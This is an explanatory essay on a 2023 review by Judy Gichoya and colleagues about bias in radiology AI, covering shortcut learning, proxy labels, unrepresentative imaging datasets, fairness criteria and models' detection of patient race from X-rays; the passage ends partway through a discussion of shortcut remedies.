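# "AI pitfalls and what not to do": Judy Gichoya and colleagues on mitigating bias in radiology AI

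## What is the review, and how does it fit Gichoya's wider work?

*AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023), by Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, reviews how artificial intelligence that reads medical images comes to serve some patients worse than others, and what developers and hospitals can do about it. The *British Journal of Radiology* published it on 20 September 2023. Its first author, Judy Wawira Gichoya, is an interventional radiologist (a doctor who uses imaging to guide procedures) and an associate professor at Emory University in Atlanta. Emory University School of Medicine's profile *Judy Gichoya* lists a medical degree from Moi University and a master's in health informatics from Indiana. Brown (2025) recounts in *Beyond the Algorithm* that she trained in Kenya at the height of the HIV epidemic, when clinics often had no organised record of who was dying or who was getting treatment,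 and that she got into computing through an open-source medical records project there.

Gichoya and three of her eight co-authors (Kaesha Thomas, Nabile Safdar and Hari Trivedi) work in Emory's radiology department. Imon Banerjee, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and Saptarshi Purkayastha work in computing and informatics departments at three other universities. Leo Anthony Celi is a physician with posts in critical care, computational physiology and biostatistics in Boston, and John Banja works at Emory's ethics centre.

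"AI pitfalls and what not to do" is a narrative review. Gichoya and colleagues describe no literature search, no rules for including or excluding studies and no method for grading the ones they cite. At least twelve of the 65 references are to work by one or more of the review's nine authors. None of this is unusual for a narrative review, and people who have built and tested radiology AI systems are well placed to say how they fail. But Gichoya and colleagues chose their own examples, so the review is best read as expert guidance, which can show that a kind of failure happens but not how often.

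### What a model learns, and how to count its errors

Suppose a hospital wants a model that finds pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on chest X-rays. Developers gather thousands of old X-rays, each labeled "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". The model computes a score between 0 and 1 for each image, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the scores closer to the labels. The developers don't specify what a pneumothorax looks like, so the model can use anything in the image that goes with the label. Doctors often treat the condition by putting a tube into the chest, so many of the positive X-rays show a tube, and a model can do well by finding tubes. Gichoya gives this example in Endovascular Today's *An Interview With Judy Wawira Gichoya, MD, MS, FSIIM* (2024). This is called shortcut learning, and it endangers patients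 who have not yet been treated, because their X-rays don't show the tube.

To use the model, the hospital has to pick a decision threshold, the score at or above which the model calls a case positive. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 new patients have a pneumothorax. With the threshold at 0.5, the model flags 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it catches, is 80%. It also flags 90 of the 900 patients without the disease, a false positive rate of 10%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.3, the same model might catch 90 of the 100 but raise 180 false alarms.

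AUROC, the figure that imaging papers most like to quote, leaves the threshold out. It is the chance that the model gives a random diseased patient a higher score than a random healthy one:

AUROC = P(score of a diseased patient > score of a healthy patient)

with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

All of these are averages over everyone tested, so they can hide how well the model works for a particular subgroup. A subgroup is a set of patients who share a characteristic such as race, sex, age or insurance. If 80 of the 100 patients with a pneumothorax have insurance, and the model catches 68 of them and 12 of the 20 uninsured patients, sensitivity is 80% overall but 85% for the insured and 60% for the uninsured. AUROC may not show such a gap, even when developers compute it separately for each subgroup. If the model scores every uninsured patient 0.1 too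 low, their ranking within the group doesn't change, so the group's AUROC stays the same, but fewer of its sick patients reach the threshold.

That gap is bias, a systematic error that adding more patients of the same kind will not remove. Gichoya and colleagues take their formal definition from medical research, where bias means systematic error introduced into sampling or testing, on purpose or not. In practice they use the word more loosely. One of their main examples of failure is a sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases at one hospital. That model performed badly overall, and they give no subgroup figures for it.

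### Bias at every stage

The review's central claim is that bias can enter at every stage of the AI lifecycle: defining the task, collecting data, building the model, testing it, deploying it and monitoring it. An error made at one stage passes to the next. The causes of bias may lie in the machine, in the people who build and use it, or in the health system around them.

The way bias passes from one stage to the next matters most to anyone trying to fix a model. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, an April 2023 roadmap by Drukker, Chen and colleagues, including Gichoya, gives an example. Developers want to predict which patients will need intensive care, so they label each past patient by whether the hospital admitted them to the intensive care unit. If staff admitted some groups less readily than others who were just as ill, those decisions become the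 correct answers in the training data, and the model learns to repeat the disparity. Testing won't expose the problem if the test labels come from the same admissions, because a model that repeats the disparity will score well. To find it, someone has to question the choice of label, which was made two stages before testing.

Gichoya and colleagues support the claim with at least one documented failure or weakness for each stage. These examples are enough to show that no stage is safe, but they don't show which stage does the most harm, so a hospital that can afford only one check couldn't use the review to choose it. The review is also inconsistent about the main difficulty. In the part on model building, Gichoya and colleagues call the lack of an agreed definition of bias the "greatest challenge". In the discussion, they describe the "most challenging issue" as the techniques for handling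 class imbalance (far more examples of one kind than another) together with hidden signals, which are information in an image that a model can use but a human expert cannot see.

Gichoya and colleagues name three obstacles that make bias hard to reduce wherever it arises. One is the lack of an agreed definition of bias. In the invented example, the hospital could lower the threshold for uninsured patients until their sensitivity also reached 85%, but more of the healthy ones would then get false alarms. An auditor who compares sensitivities would call the result fair, while one who compares false positive rates might call it biased. In September 2025, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) still reported in *Addressing Bias in Imaging AI to Improve Patient Equity* that there was no universal agreement on what makes a model biased. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial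 intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a 2026 review, found that newer guidelines for medical AI address fairness with "minimal specificity".

Another obstacle is the habit of treating bias as purely statistical, which leaves out the patients and communities affected by the errors. The last obstacle is that developers tend to look for bias after they have built a model, whereas Gichoya and colleagues think fairness should be "a deliverable by design", with checks that start at data collection and continue after deployment. The field has at least begun to describe bias in these terms. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, from 2025, defines AI bias as bias occurring at any stage of the lifecycle.

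### Before and after the review

The complaint about timing goes back to *Equity in essence* (2021), a commentary Gichoya wrote with Liam McCoy, Celi and Marzyeh Ghassemi. They observed that guidelines for machine learning in medicine treated fairness as an afterthought, and that although nearly all mentioned it, hardly any engaged with it. In the subtitle, they call for fairness to be "operationalised", meaning turned into steps that one person can carry out and another can check.

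Two other 2023 papers do parts of that job. Drukker and colleagues, a team that included scientists from the US Food and Drug Administration, catalogued 29 sources of bias across five stages, starting with data collection, and suggested ways to reduce them. The *British Journal of Radiology* review starts one step earlier, with the choice of what to predict. *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) shares five authors with the review, including Gichoya. It connects shortcuts to unequal treatment. Models can detect a patient's age, sex and race from an image, so a model may use those traits to predict disease even when developers never supply them as inputs. The paper also warns that most of the available bias toolkits have been tried mainly outside medicine.

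The review partly meets the standard set in *Equity in essence*. It shows developers where to look for bias, but doesn't specify how large a gap between subgroups is too large. In *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (2024), Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues, again including Gichoya, went further and asked for subgroup analysis in every project and explicit limits on disparities.

Gichoya's interviews since then mostly repeat the review's themes, sometimes with better examples. "Bias is not just a mathematical function," she told Brown. "It exists in context." Speaking to Endovascular Today, she described three hospitals where she had trained or worked. Two mainly treated a type of liver disease with radioactive beads, and the third mostly used chemotherapy delivered through an artery, followed by ablation. A model trained to predict outcomes at any one of them would learn that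 hospital's treatment habits as well as the biology, and would probably perform poorly elsewhere.

The review presents hidden signals chiefly as a danger, because if a model can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, race may influence its predictions without anyone noticing. In the 2024 interview, Gichoya also described these signals as a resource that could "transform population health" by showing what a radiologist cannot see, such as signs of early ageing or of high future costs. She still says that nobody knows why the signals are there. She has also changed her mind about synthetic data, which are images that a model generates to replace real patients' scans. In 2023 she and her co-authors reported that such images also carried signals of race and that their use in testing needed more work. A year later she said that she had been sceptical at first but that synthetic data sets had proven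 valuable, and she was adding them to her laboratory's collection.

Gichoya departs most sharply from the review on whether to use a model known to work unequally. She described to Brown an HIV prevention model that improved outcomes for men but not for women. "I would still deploy it because it saves lives," she said, adding that she would use the occasion to find out why women were not benefiting and put solutions in place. The review contains no such statement, and it calls the choice of a "bias-proof" feature or outcome critical. Her reasoning is hard to fault on the facts she gives, because withholding the model would deprive men of its benefit without helping women. But it depends on women being no worse off than before and on somebody doing the follow-up. A radiology model that wrongly clears the X-rays of one group fails the first condition, because false reassurance can delay a diagnosis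 that a doctor would otherwise have made.

Gichoya's more recent topics also concern deployment. In 2025 she warned clinicians that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, can be as dangerous as bias in the algorithm. AIM-AHEAD's *AI Optimization Subcore Office Hours and Discussion Forum* announced three subjects for her talk of 12 February 2026: quality control of labels, monitoring in real use, and surveillance of products after they reach the market.

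### Do diverse teams help?

Above all, Gichoya and colleagues recommend that diverse teams build medical AI. They say they "cannot overemphasize" this, and they repeat it in the last sentence of their conclusion. Sometimes they mean diversity of expertise, as when they want clinicians, data analysts and patient advocates to work together, or social scientists to explain what a convenient measure really captures. Elsewhere they write simply of "diverse teams", alongside diverse data sets, without specifying the kind of diversity.

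The evidence they offer is thin. They cite a systematic review of models that predicted COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans, which found that the models had little clinical use because of small training sets, variable data and other flaws in method. They write that these flaws "likely" reflect a lack of diversity in the development teams. That may be right, but one would also expect small and variable data sets from any team working in a hurry on a new disease. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing models built by mixed teams with models built by uniform ones, and "AI pitfalls and what not to do" cites no such comparison and no trial.

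The lifecycle claim still offers a decent argument for the recommendation. If the worst errors are in the choice of label or outcome, testing accuracy against that label will miss them, and catching them takes a person who knows how the label came about. For example, an intensive care nurse may know which patients wait longest for a bed, which a data scientist might not learn from a spreadsheet of admissions. This is a reason to expect mixed teams to notice more errors, but we can't infer from it how many more they would notice or whether they would act on them.

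Two of the nine had doubts about that last point. In *Fairness as an afterthought*, published two months after the review, Banja, Gichoya and colleagues (2023) call culturally diverse teams perhaps the most popular route to a democratic voice on fairness, but they see problems with the approach. A team may look diverse and still think alike, and nobody has a measure of when a team is diverse enough. They worry most that there is no rule for settling disputes within a team. They imagine data scientists building a model to ration scarce hospital care in a new COVID wave. Some want to weight it in favour of poor and homeless patients, whose worse prognosis they blame on past injustice. Others want the same rule for everyone, and a third group would put essential workers first. A more diverse team would be more likely to include all three views, but its diversity would not help it choose among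 them.

Banja and colleagues propose that developers and clinicians negotiate fairness case by case, for as long as the model is in use. One of their hypothetical cases shows how this could help. A clinic plans to double-book the slots of patients whom a model expects to miss their appointments, and staff object that when the model is wrong, poorer patients will bear the longer waits and shorter visits. The two sides might agree to double-book only short visits, or only quiet periods of the week. A statistical correction to the model would not have produced that compromise, which changes how the clinic uses the prediction rather than the prediction itself. The compromise also required someone who knew the clinic's weekly schedule. Patients are the people most often missing from such negotiations, and none of the review's nine authors lists a patient organisation or a social science department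 as an affiliation.

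## How does bias enter before a model is trained?

### Choosing what to predict

Before developers collect any images, they have to decide what the model will predict. Hospitals often don't record the thing that matters, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Gichoya and colleagues' main example, which comes from outside imaging, is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their insurance claims and health records.

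The algorithm used a year of claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. This made sense if the patients with the highest future costs also had the greatest need.

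As a forecast of costs, the algorithm treated both groups about equally. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But patients with the same score were not equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. If R is the risk score, C the cost, H the number of chronic conditions and E an average, then roughly

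E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White]

but

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

Both can be true because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and work, and to mistrust and discrimination in patients' dealings with doctors. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the gap, even if it isn't given patients' race.

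To estimate how many people this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The doctors who made the final decisions had corrected very little of the disparity. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores.

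Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total cost.

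The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Replacing the label with one that combined health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, since the data and the training method stayed the same. Gichoya and colleagues overstate how widely hospitals used the algorithm. They write of hundreds of millions of patients, but the original paper gives roughly 200 million a year for all such tools combined.

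Even the better label is a proxy, because it counts a chronic condition only once a doctor has diagnosed it. People who rarely see a doctor will therefore look healthier than they are. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this concern by checking laboratory results and blood pressure, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, though patients also need a visit to get those measurements.

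The review's other example shows that a proxy can be accurate and still do harm. To free beds faster, a hospital planned to predict how long patients would stay and send case managers, who help arrange discharge, to those with the shortest predicted stays. Patients from poorer postcodes tended to stay longer, and the model learned to predict this. Case managers would therefore have passed over the people who may have had the most trouble getting home. The hospital abandoned the model before using it. A better label might not have helped, because the hospital had decided to help the patients who needed it least.

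Gichoya and colleagues advise developers to ask whether the proxy records a systemic bias, and they name readmissions and missed appointments as other suspect measures. The label experiments suggest that a "bias-proof" outcome may not exist. It would be more practical to train the same model on several plausible labels and compare which patients each version selects, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

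### Who is in the data

Gichoya and colleagues report that the data used to train imaging models come largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, with none from 34 states. The figures come from a survey that Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) summarise for policymakers in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*. They found 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained diagnostic models on US patients, in six specialties including radiology, dermatology and pathology. In 56 of these studies, they could trace at least one group of patients to a particular state. California appeared in 22 of the 56, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. According to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), 71% of the traceable studies used patients from at least one of the three states, and about 60% used patients from those states only.

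The review reports the figures correctly, but they are counts of studies, not patients. The other 18 studies used only data pooled across several states, and some of those patients may well have come from the 34 "missing" states. The survey also didn't test whether models trained in Boston or Palo Alto fail in a state like Alabama. Altman said researchers still needed to understand the imbalance's impact before deciding whether large investments to remove it were worthwhile.

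The pattern is similar worldwide. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, published in March 2026, covers 164 studies that gave a location. China supplied 28.7% of the patient cohorts and the United States 18.9%. High-income and upper-middle-income countries together supplied 95.1%, and low-income countries supplied none.

Datasets often don't show whose images they contain. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Demographic Reporting in Publicly Available Chest Radiograph Data Sets*, examined 23 collections of chest X-rays. Most gave age and sex, but only two (8.7%) gave race or ethnicity and one (4.3%) gave insurance status, as the review reports. RSNA's *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* (2025) instead puts the share with race or ethnicity at 17%, and Carey, in *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias*, changes this to 17% of "study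 participants". The original abstract supports neither claim. The figure may come from the four datasets (17%) that gave no demographic information.

Newer counts show little progress:

| Source | What it counted | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (October 2025) | 390 clinical AI studies | About 84% gave no ethnicity data; 44% among US studies |
| *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (October 2025 version) | 117 public imaging datasets with usable ages | Children were under 1% of patients |
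| Walston, Takita and colleagues (June 2026) | 545 validation studies of commercial radiology AI | 45 (8%) gave the racial or ethnic make-up of their patients |

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, looked at the patients on whom researchers tested finished products, not at training data, so their 8% isn't a direct update of the 8.7%. They found no sign that recent studies were more likely to report race or ethnicity than older ones. The figure for children is easier to interpret because we can compare it with children's share of all imaging examinations, which was 4% in seven US healthcare systems.

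Incomplete demographic records can also mislead. MIMIC-CXR is a collection of about 370,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. According to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, a 2021 study led by the review's co-author Seyyed-Kalantari, the hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care. About 100,000 X-rays from people who went no further than the emergency department therefore lack both. As a result, comparisons of a model's accuracy by race in MIMIC-CXR include only patients who were at some point ill enough for intensive care.

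Even a large dataset can include too few people from some groups. Gichoya and colleagues note that only 6% of the 500,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study, have non-European ancestry. That is about 30,000 people, probably enough to study a common disease, but there may be only a handful of cases of a rarer disease among people of, for example, West African descent.

### Patients who never reach the scanner

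Even if a hospital shared every scan it has ever made, with complete records, the dataset would leave out the people it never scanned. The review's best example is cardiac arrest. Black and Hispanic people whose cardiac arrest is witnessed are less likely than White people to get CPR from a bystander, whatever the neighbourhood's income level. Some of them die before they can be scanned, so a dataset for predicting heart disease outcomes never includes them.

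Black and Hispanic patients are underrepresented in the data, and those who survive to be scanned may also differ from those who died, perhaps because their cardiac arrests were milder or an ambulance was closer. A model trained on the survivors could then underestimate how dangerous the same disease is in the group as a whole. Developers can't fix this by giving the survivors' scans more weight, because the missing patients were different.

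Most selection is less dramatic. *Inequity in imaging*, a 2025 statement from the European Society of Radiology by Parkar, Offiah and colleagues, reports that 41% of non-white emergency patients receive imaging, compared with 49% of white patients. A systematic review from August 2026, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, also found that minority patients were less likely to get diagnostic scans. We can't tell from these rates how many patients went without a scan they needed, because doctors may also order unnecessary scans for white patients. The reason for the gap makes little difference for a model, because either way the white and Black patients in the dataset were selected differently, and one group's scans may show more advanced disease on average.

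Faulty measurements can have the same effect. A pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, can give falsely high readings in people with darker skin. Suppose two patients with pneumonia both have a true oxygen level of 88%, which would worry most doctors. The clip shows 88% for one and 93% for the other, who has darker skin. The doctor orders a chest scan for the first patient and sends the second home. If the second patient comes back three days later, much sicker, the dataset will contain a scan of that patient's severe pneumonia but none of the early stage. A model would have few chances to learn what early pneumonia looks like in such patients. Gichoya and colleagues call this a "cascade effect" and add estimates of kidney function and intensive care severity scores to the list of suspect measurements. The mechanism is plausible, but the size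 of its effect is unknown because they don't give figures for how many scans go missing this way.

### When the label is wrong

The review covers labelling only briefly. It lists "suboptimal quality annotations" among the problems with datasets and mentions that the creators of ImageNet, a huge collection of everyday photographs, had to revise its labels. It doesn't explain what happens when labels are worse for some patients than for others.

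Chest X-ray datasets show how bias can enter before training. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* describes three of the largest public collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health. In all three, software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. A label can therefore be wrong because the radiologist missed a finding or left it out of the report, or because the software misinterpreted the text.

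Suppose that 100 uninsured patients in such a collection have a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but the labels record only 80 of them. In training, the model learns from the other 20 X-rays that a collapsed lung is normal in this kind of patient. Models can detect insurance status from a chest X-ray, so they can learn a separate rule for the uninsured. In testing, a model that finds all 100 cases has 20 of them counted as false positives. A model that has learned to copy the labels misses those 20 cases, but it gets a better score because it has no false positives and its measured sensitivity is still 100%. If the labels for insured patients are complete, the test will show 100% sensitivity for both groups, even though the model misses one in five cases among the uninsured.

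The 20% error rate is invented. Parkar and colleagues warn that radiologists' implicit bias may lead them to overlook disease in minority patients, but they don't measure how often this happens. A hospital could find out by having several radiologists relabel a sample of images from each group without seeing the original reports. *Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025), a report on a Spanish project on diseases of ageing, similarly recommends that no clinical label should depend on a single professional. Having several radiologists label each image is expensive, but a hospital needs to do it only for the test set to learn whether the model's measured accuracy can be trusted.

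### Repairing the data

Gichoya and colleagues' first broad principle for reducing bias is to collect data from more kinds of patients. MIDRC, a US imaging collection that grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic, is one large attempt to do this. *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, which Gichoya co-wrote, tracked how closely MIDRC's patients matched the US census over time by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Such a check lets the people who run a collection notice a gap while they can still recruit more hospitals. But even a collection that matches the census can be missing the patients who died before a scan. And a group that makes up 1% of the population will make up 1% of a representative dataset, which may be too few people to test a model on.

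Researchers often combine small groups under "Other", which the review warns against. Yi, Bachina and colleagues (2025) give good evidence for this warning in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Evaluation of AI Algorithmic Biases in Radiology*, which shows that broad racial categories can hide large gaps. When they split groups such as "Asian" into Korean, Indian and so on, the differences in missed diagnoses within a broad group were often larger than the differences between broad groups. Splitting groups also makes the estimates less certain, because each group has fewer patients. If a model catches 16 of 20 sick patients in a small group, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. It's still better to publish the small group's result with its interval than to merge the group into a category that doesn't describe its members.

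A category can also be missing. Arias-Duart and colleagues found that a hearing-loss study had classified occupations using a standard list with no entry for homemakers. When the team added one, 35% of the women and none of the men belonged in it.

The 2025 guidance is more specific than the review about what to record. As RSNA summarises it, a dataset should include at least age, sex or gender, race and ethnicity, and should keep race separate from ethnicity and sex from gender. Carey adds the technical details the team wants: the view, the hospital, the scanner's make and model, and whether the patient was an inpatient. With these, a developer can check whether an apparent racial gap is due to a difference between two hospitals' machines. The minimum set omits insurance and income, but the length-of-stay example suggests that it should include them.

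Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* reports the team's view that ideas of race and ethnicity don't necessarily carry over from one society to another. Gichoya and colleagues also note that some countries prohibit the collection of such data, citing an account of French policy. Developers in those countries can't simply follow the advice to report race. The 2025 team describes a partial solution, in which a model predicts patients' demographics from their images and statisticians use the predictions to calculate the largest possible disparity. Lawyers would have to decide whether a hospital may infer from an X-ray what the law forbids it to ask, and patients might reasonably object even if the practice is legal.

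For data that already exist, the review recommends datasheets, which describe how a dataset was collected and what it is suitable for. It cites *Structured dataset documentation* (2021), in which Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues provide a datasheet for CheXpert. A datasheet can't supply missing patients, but it takes little effort and can prevent a serious mistake. With one sentence about which patients in MIMIC-CXR have their race recorded, a developer would know not to treat intensive care patients as typical. *Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets* reviewed 192 datasets and found that only 48% documented which country the patients came from.

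RadImageNet, published in 2022, is a public collection of 1.35 million radiology images that Gichoya and colleagues call a milestone. Developers can train a model on it first and then adjust the model with a much smaller set of their own, a method known as transfer learning. This should reduce the demand for "Frankenstein" datasets, the review's term for datasets that people assemble from other datasets and pass on under a new name. The same patient's X-ray can then end up in both the training set and the test set, which makes the test too easy. But RadImageNet mainly makes development more efficient. The review gives no breakdown of its patients by race, sex or income, and any fault in a shared starting dataset could spread to many models.

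Synthetic images could in principle fill the gaps directly, since a developer could generate as many scans as needed of any group. Gichoya and colleagues tried this with RoentGen, a model that generates chest X-rays from a written description. They asked for images of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with and without chest tubes, which could be used to test whether a diagnostic model recognises the condition or only the tube. The tubes came out in fragments, and the images without tubes showed no obvious pneumothorax, so training a model on those images would have taught it to mistake normal lungs for collapsed ones.

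They published only four images, from an early generator, so this is a warning rather than a measurement. RSNA's account of the 2025 guidance cites work in which synthetic training images narrowed the gaps between groups, though Physics World describes the technology as still in development. Radiologists would have to inspect at least a sample of the images, which takes away some of the savings. A generator also can't easily make up for patients who were never scanned, because it learns from existing images. If those include only severe cases from some group, it has little basis for producing mild ones.

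## Can developers remove bias while building a model?

### What would a fair model do?

Before developers can remove bias from a model, they have to decide what a fair model would do. In the review, Gichoya and colleagues want them to settle this with clinicians, patients and communities, and list several options. One is individual fairness, which means treating similar patients similarly. If f(x) is the model's score for patient x, and d(x, y) measures how much two patients differ in ways that matter medically, then individual fairness requires that

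|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

The formula is only as good as d, its measure of how similar two patients are. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether two patients with identical X-rays still count as similar if one of them is homeless.

The other options compare groups. In the formulas below, A is a patient's group, Y is 1 if the patient has the disease, and Ŷ is 1 if the model classifies the case as positive.

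- Fairness through unawareness: the model never receives A as an input, so Ŷ = f(X), where X leaves out A.
- Demographic parity: equal rates of positive calls, or P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
- Equal opportunity: equal sensitivity, or P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).
- Equalized odds: equal sensitivity and also an equal false positive rate, or P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b).

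The review describes demographic parity as an equal composition of images from Black and White patients, but the term normally refers to a model's predictions, not its dataset. A model trained on equal numbers of images from each group can easily fail to achieve demographic parity.

Suppose a model reads the X-rays of two groups of 1,000 people each. The disease rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

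| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 80 | 160 |
| Flagged, without the disease | 90 | 80 |
| All flagged | 170 | 240 |

Equalized odds holds, but demographic parity fails, because the model flags 17% of group A and 24% of the other group. To match the other group's 240 flags, the hospital would have to flag 70 more people in group A. The model missed only 20 sick people in that group, so at least 50 of the 70 would be healthy people flagged by mistake. Demographic parity is therefore a poor goal for a diagnostic model when the groups really differ in how often they have the disease. It makes more sense when there is reason to doubt the recorded difference.

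Equalized odds has problems too. A positive call is less reliable in group A, where 47% are correct (80 of 170), than in group B, where 67% are correct (160 of 240). Both error rates depend on the labels, which may be less accurate for one group. Developers can also satisfy the criterion by making the model worse for the group it serves better. Huti, Lee and colleagues (2023) warn against this "levelling down" in *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models*.

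Gichoya and colleagues advise against relying on mathematical criteria alone, since these can miss systemic problems. In the example, none of the formulas accounts for why group B has twice as much disease. If its members can't get preventive care, that is the main injustice, and a model could satisfy equalized odds perfectly without changing it.

### A signal radiologists can't see

Fairness through unawareness is the easiest criterion to meet, because developers only have to leave race out of the inputs. In imaging this achieves little, since a model can infer race from the image itself. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues provided the main evidence in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). They trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone, using three chest X-ray collections with about 209,000 patients in total, and smaller sets of chest CT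 scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

The chest X-ray models identified patients' race with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the hospital and the racial group, when tested on images from hospitals that had not supplied training data. The AUROC for mammograms was 0.81. Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could identify race from such images.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and patients' disease labels with 0.61 at most. A model given age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, made almost no difference to how well a model predicted race from the images. But the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they trained a model on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group.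 They list this figure without discussing it, and a smaller training set may account for part of the drop.

They also tried to destroy the signal by degrading the images. A high-pass filter removes broad shapes and leaves only fine texture. Models still predicted race well from images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. In most cases, the models did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUROC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the models did better than chance.

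Other kinds of damage did weaken the models' ability to detect race. The AUROC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 on noisy images and between 0.64 and 0.72 on blurred ones. The paper's claim that neither noise nor any reasonable loss of resolution "mitigated" this ability is therefore too strong. But a hospital couldn't use such images for diagnosis anyway, so in practice developers still can't delete race from an X-ray.

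The finding may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models trained on echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex well across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well. They seemed to predict race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

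### Does a diagnostic model use race?

A model that can detect race doesn't necessarily use race to diagnose disease. The 2022 paper blurs this distinction. Gichoya and colleagues write that their work "did not establish new disparities" in performance, but three sentences later they write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. Their experiments support only the first statement. They trained models to predict race, so the results show what a model can learn when race is its training target.

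In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) distinguish between the two claims. They trained a model to diagnose chest diseases, froze it, and then tested how well a simple classifier could predict race from its internal features. The AUROC was 0.64, far below the 0.9 or higher that models built to predict race reach. They also cite work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in a diagnostic model as in one trained on everyday photographs. If training on disease labels had made the diagnostic model rely on race, one would expect it to contain more racial information than the other model.

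There is no standard test for whether a model uses race. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the review's co-author Celi, applied 13 detection methods to the internal features of several models. On Stanford's chest X-rays, six or seven of the methods flagged race. But three of the 13 also flagged a signal every time in artificial data that contained none. Without those three, three or four of the remaining ten methods flagged race on the Stanford X-rays, and two of the ten did on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital. Even a correct detection shows only that information about race is present. To show that a model uses it, researchers would have to change the racial signal in an image without changing the disease and see whether the diagnosis changes, but nobody has managed to isolate that signal.

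Gichoya and colleagues write only that the race signal "may" inform clinical predictions. Developers have good reason to look for this effect, but shouldn't assume that race detection explains every gap they find.

### Taking shortcuts away

Race is an unusually difficult case because the signal is spread across the whole image. Other shortcuts, such as the hospital or dataset an image came from, are easier to identify, and the review lists three remedies for them. Histogram equalization redistributes the shades of grey so that images from different machines have similar contrast. Lung masking blacks out everything except the lungs, including any markers in the corners. Feature disentanglement changes how the model is trained rather than the images.

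For disentanglement, the review cites *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification* (2022), by Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues. The study used COVIDx, which other researchers had assembled from five datasets. All of its normal images and nearly all of its ordinary pneumonia images came from one dataset, and all 421 COVID-19 images came from the other four. A model could therefore identify COVID-19 by recognising which dataset an image came from.

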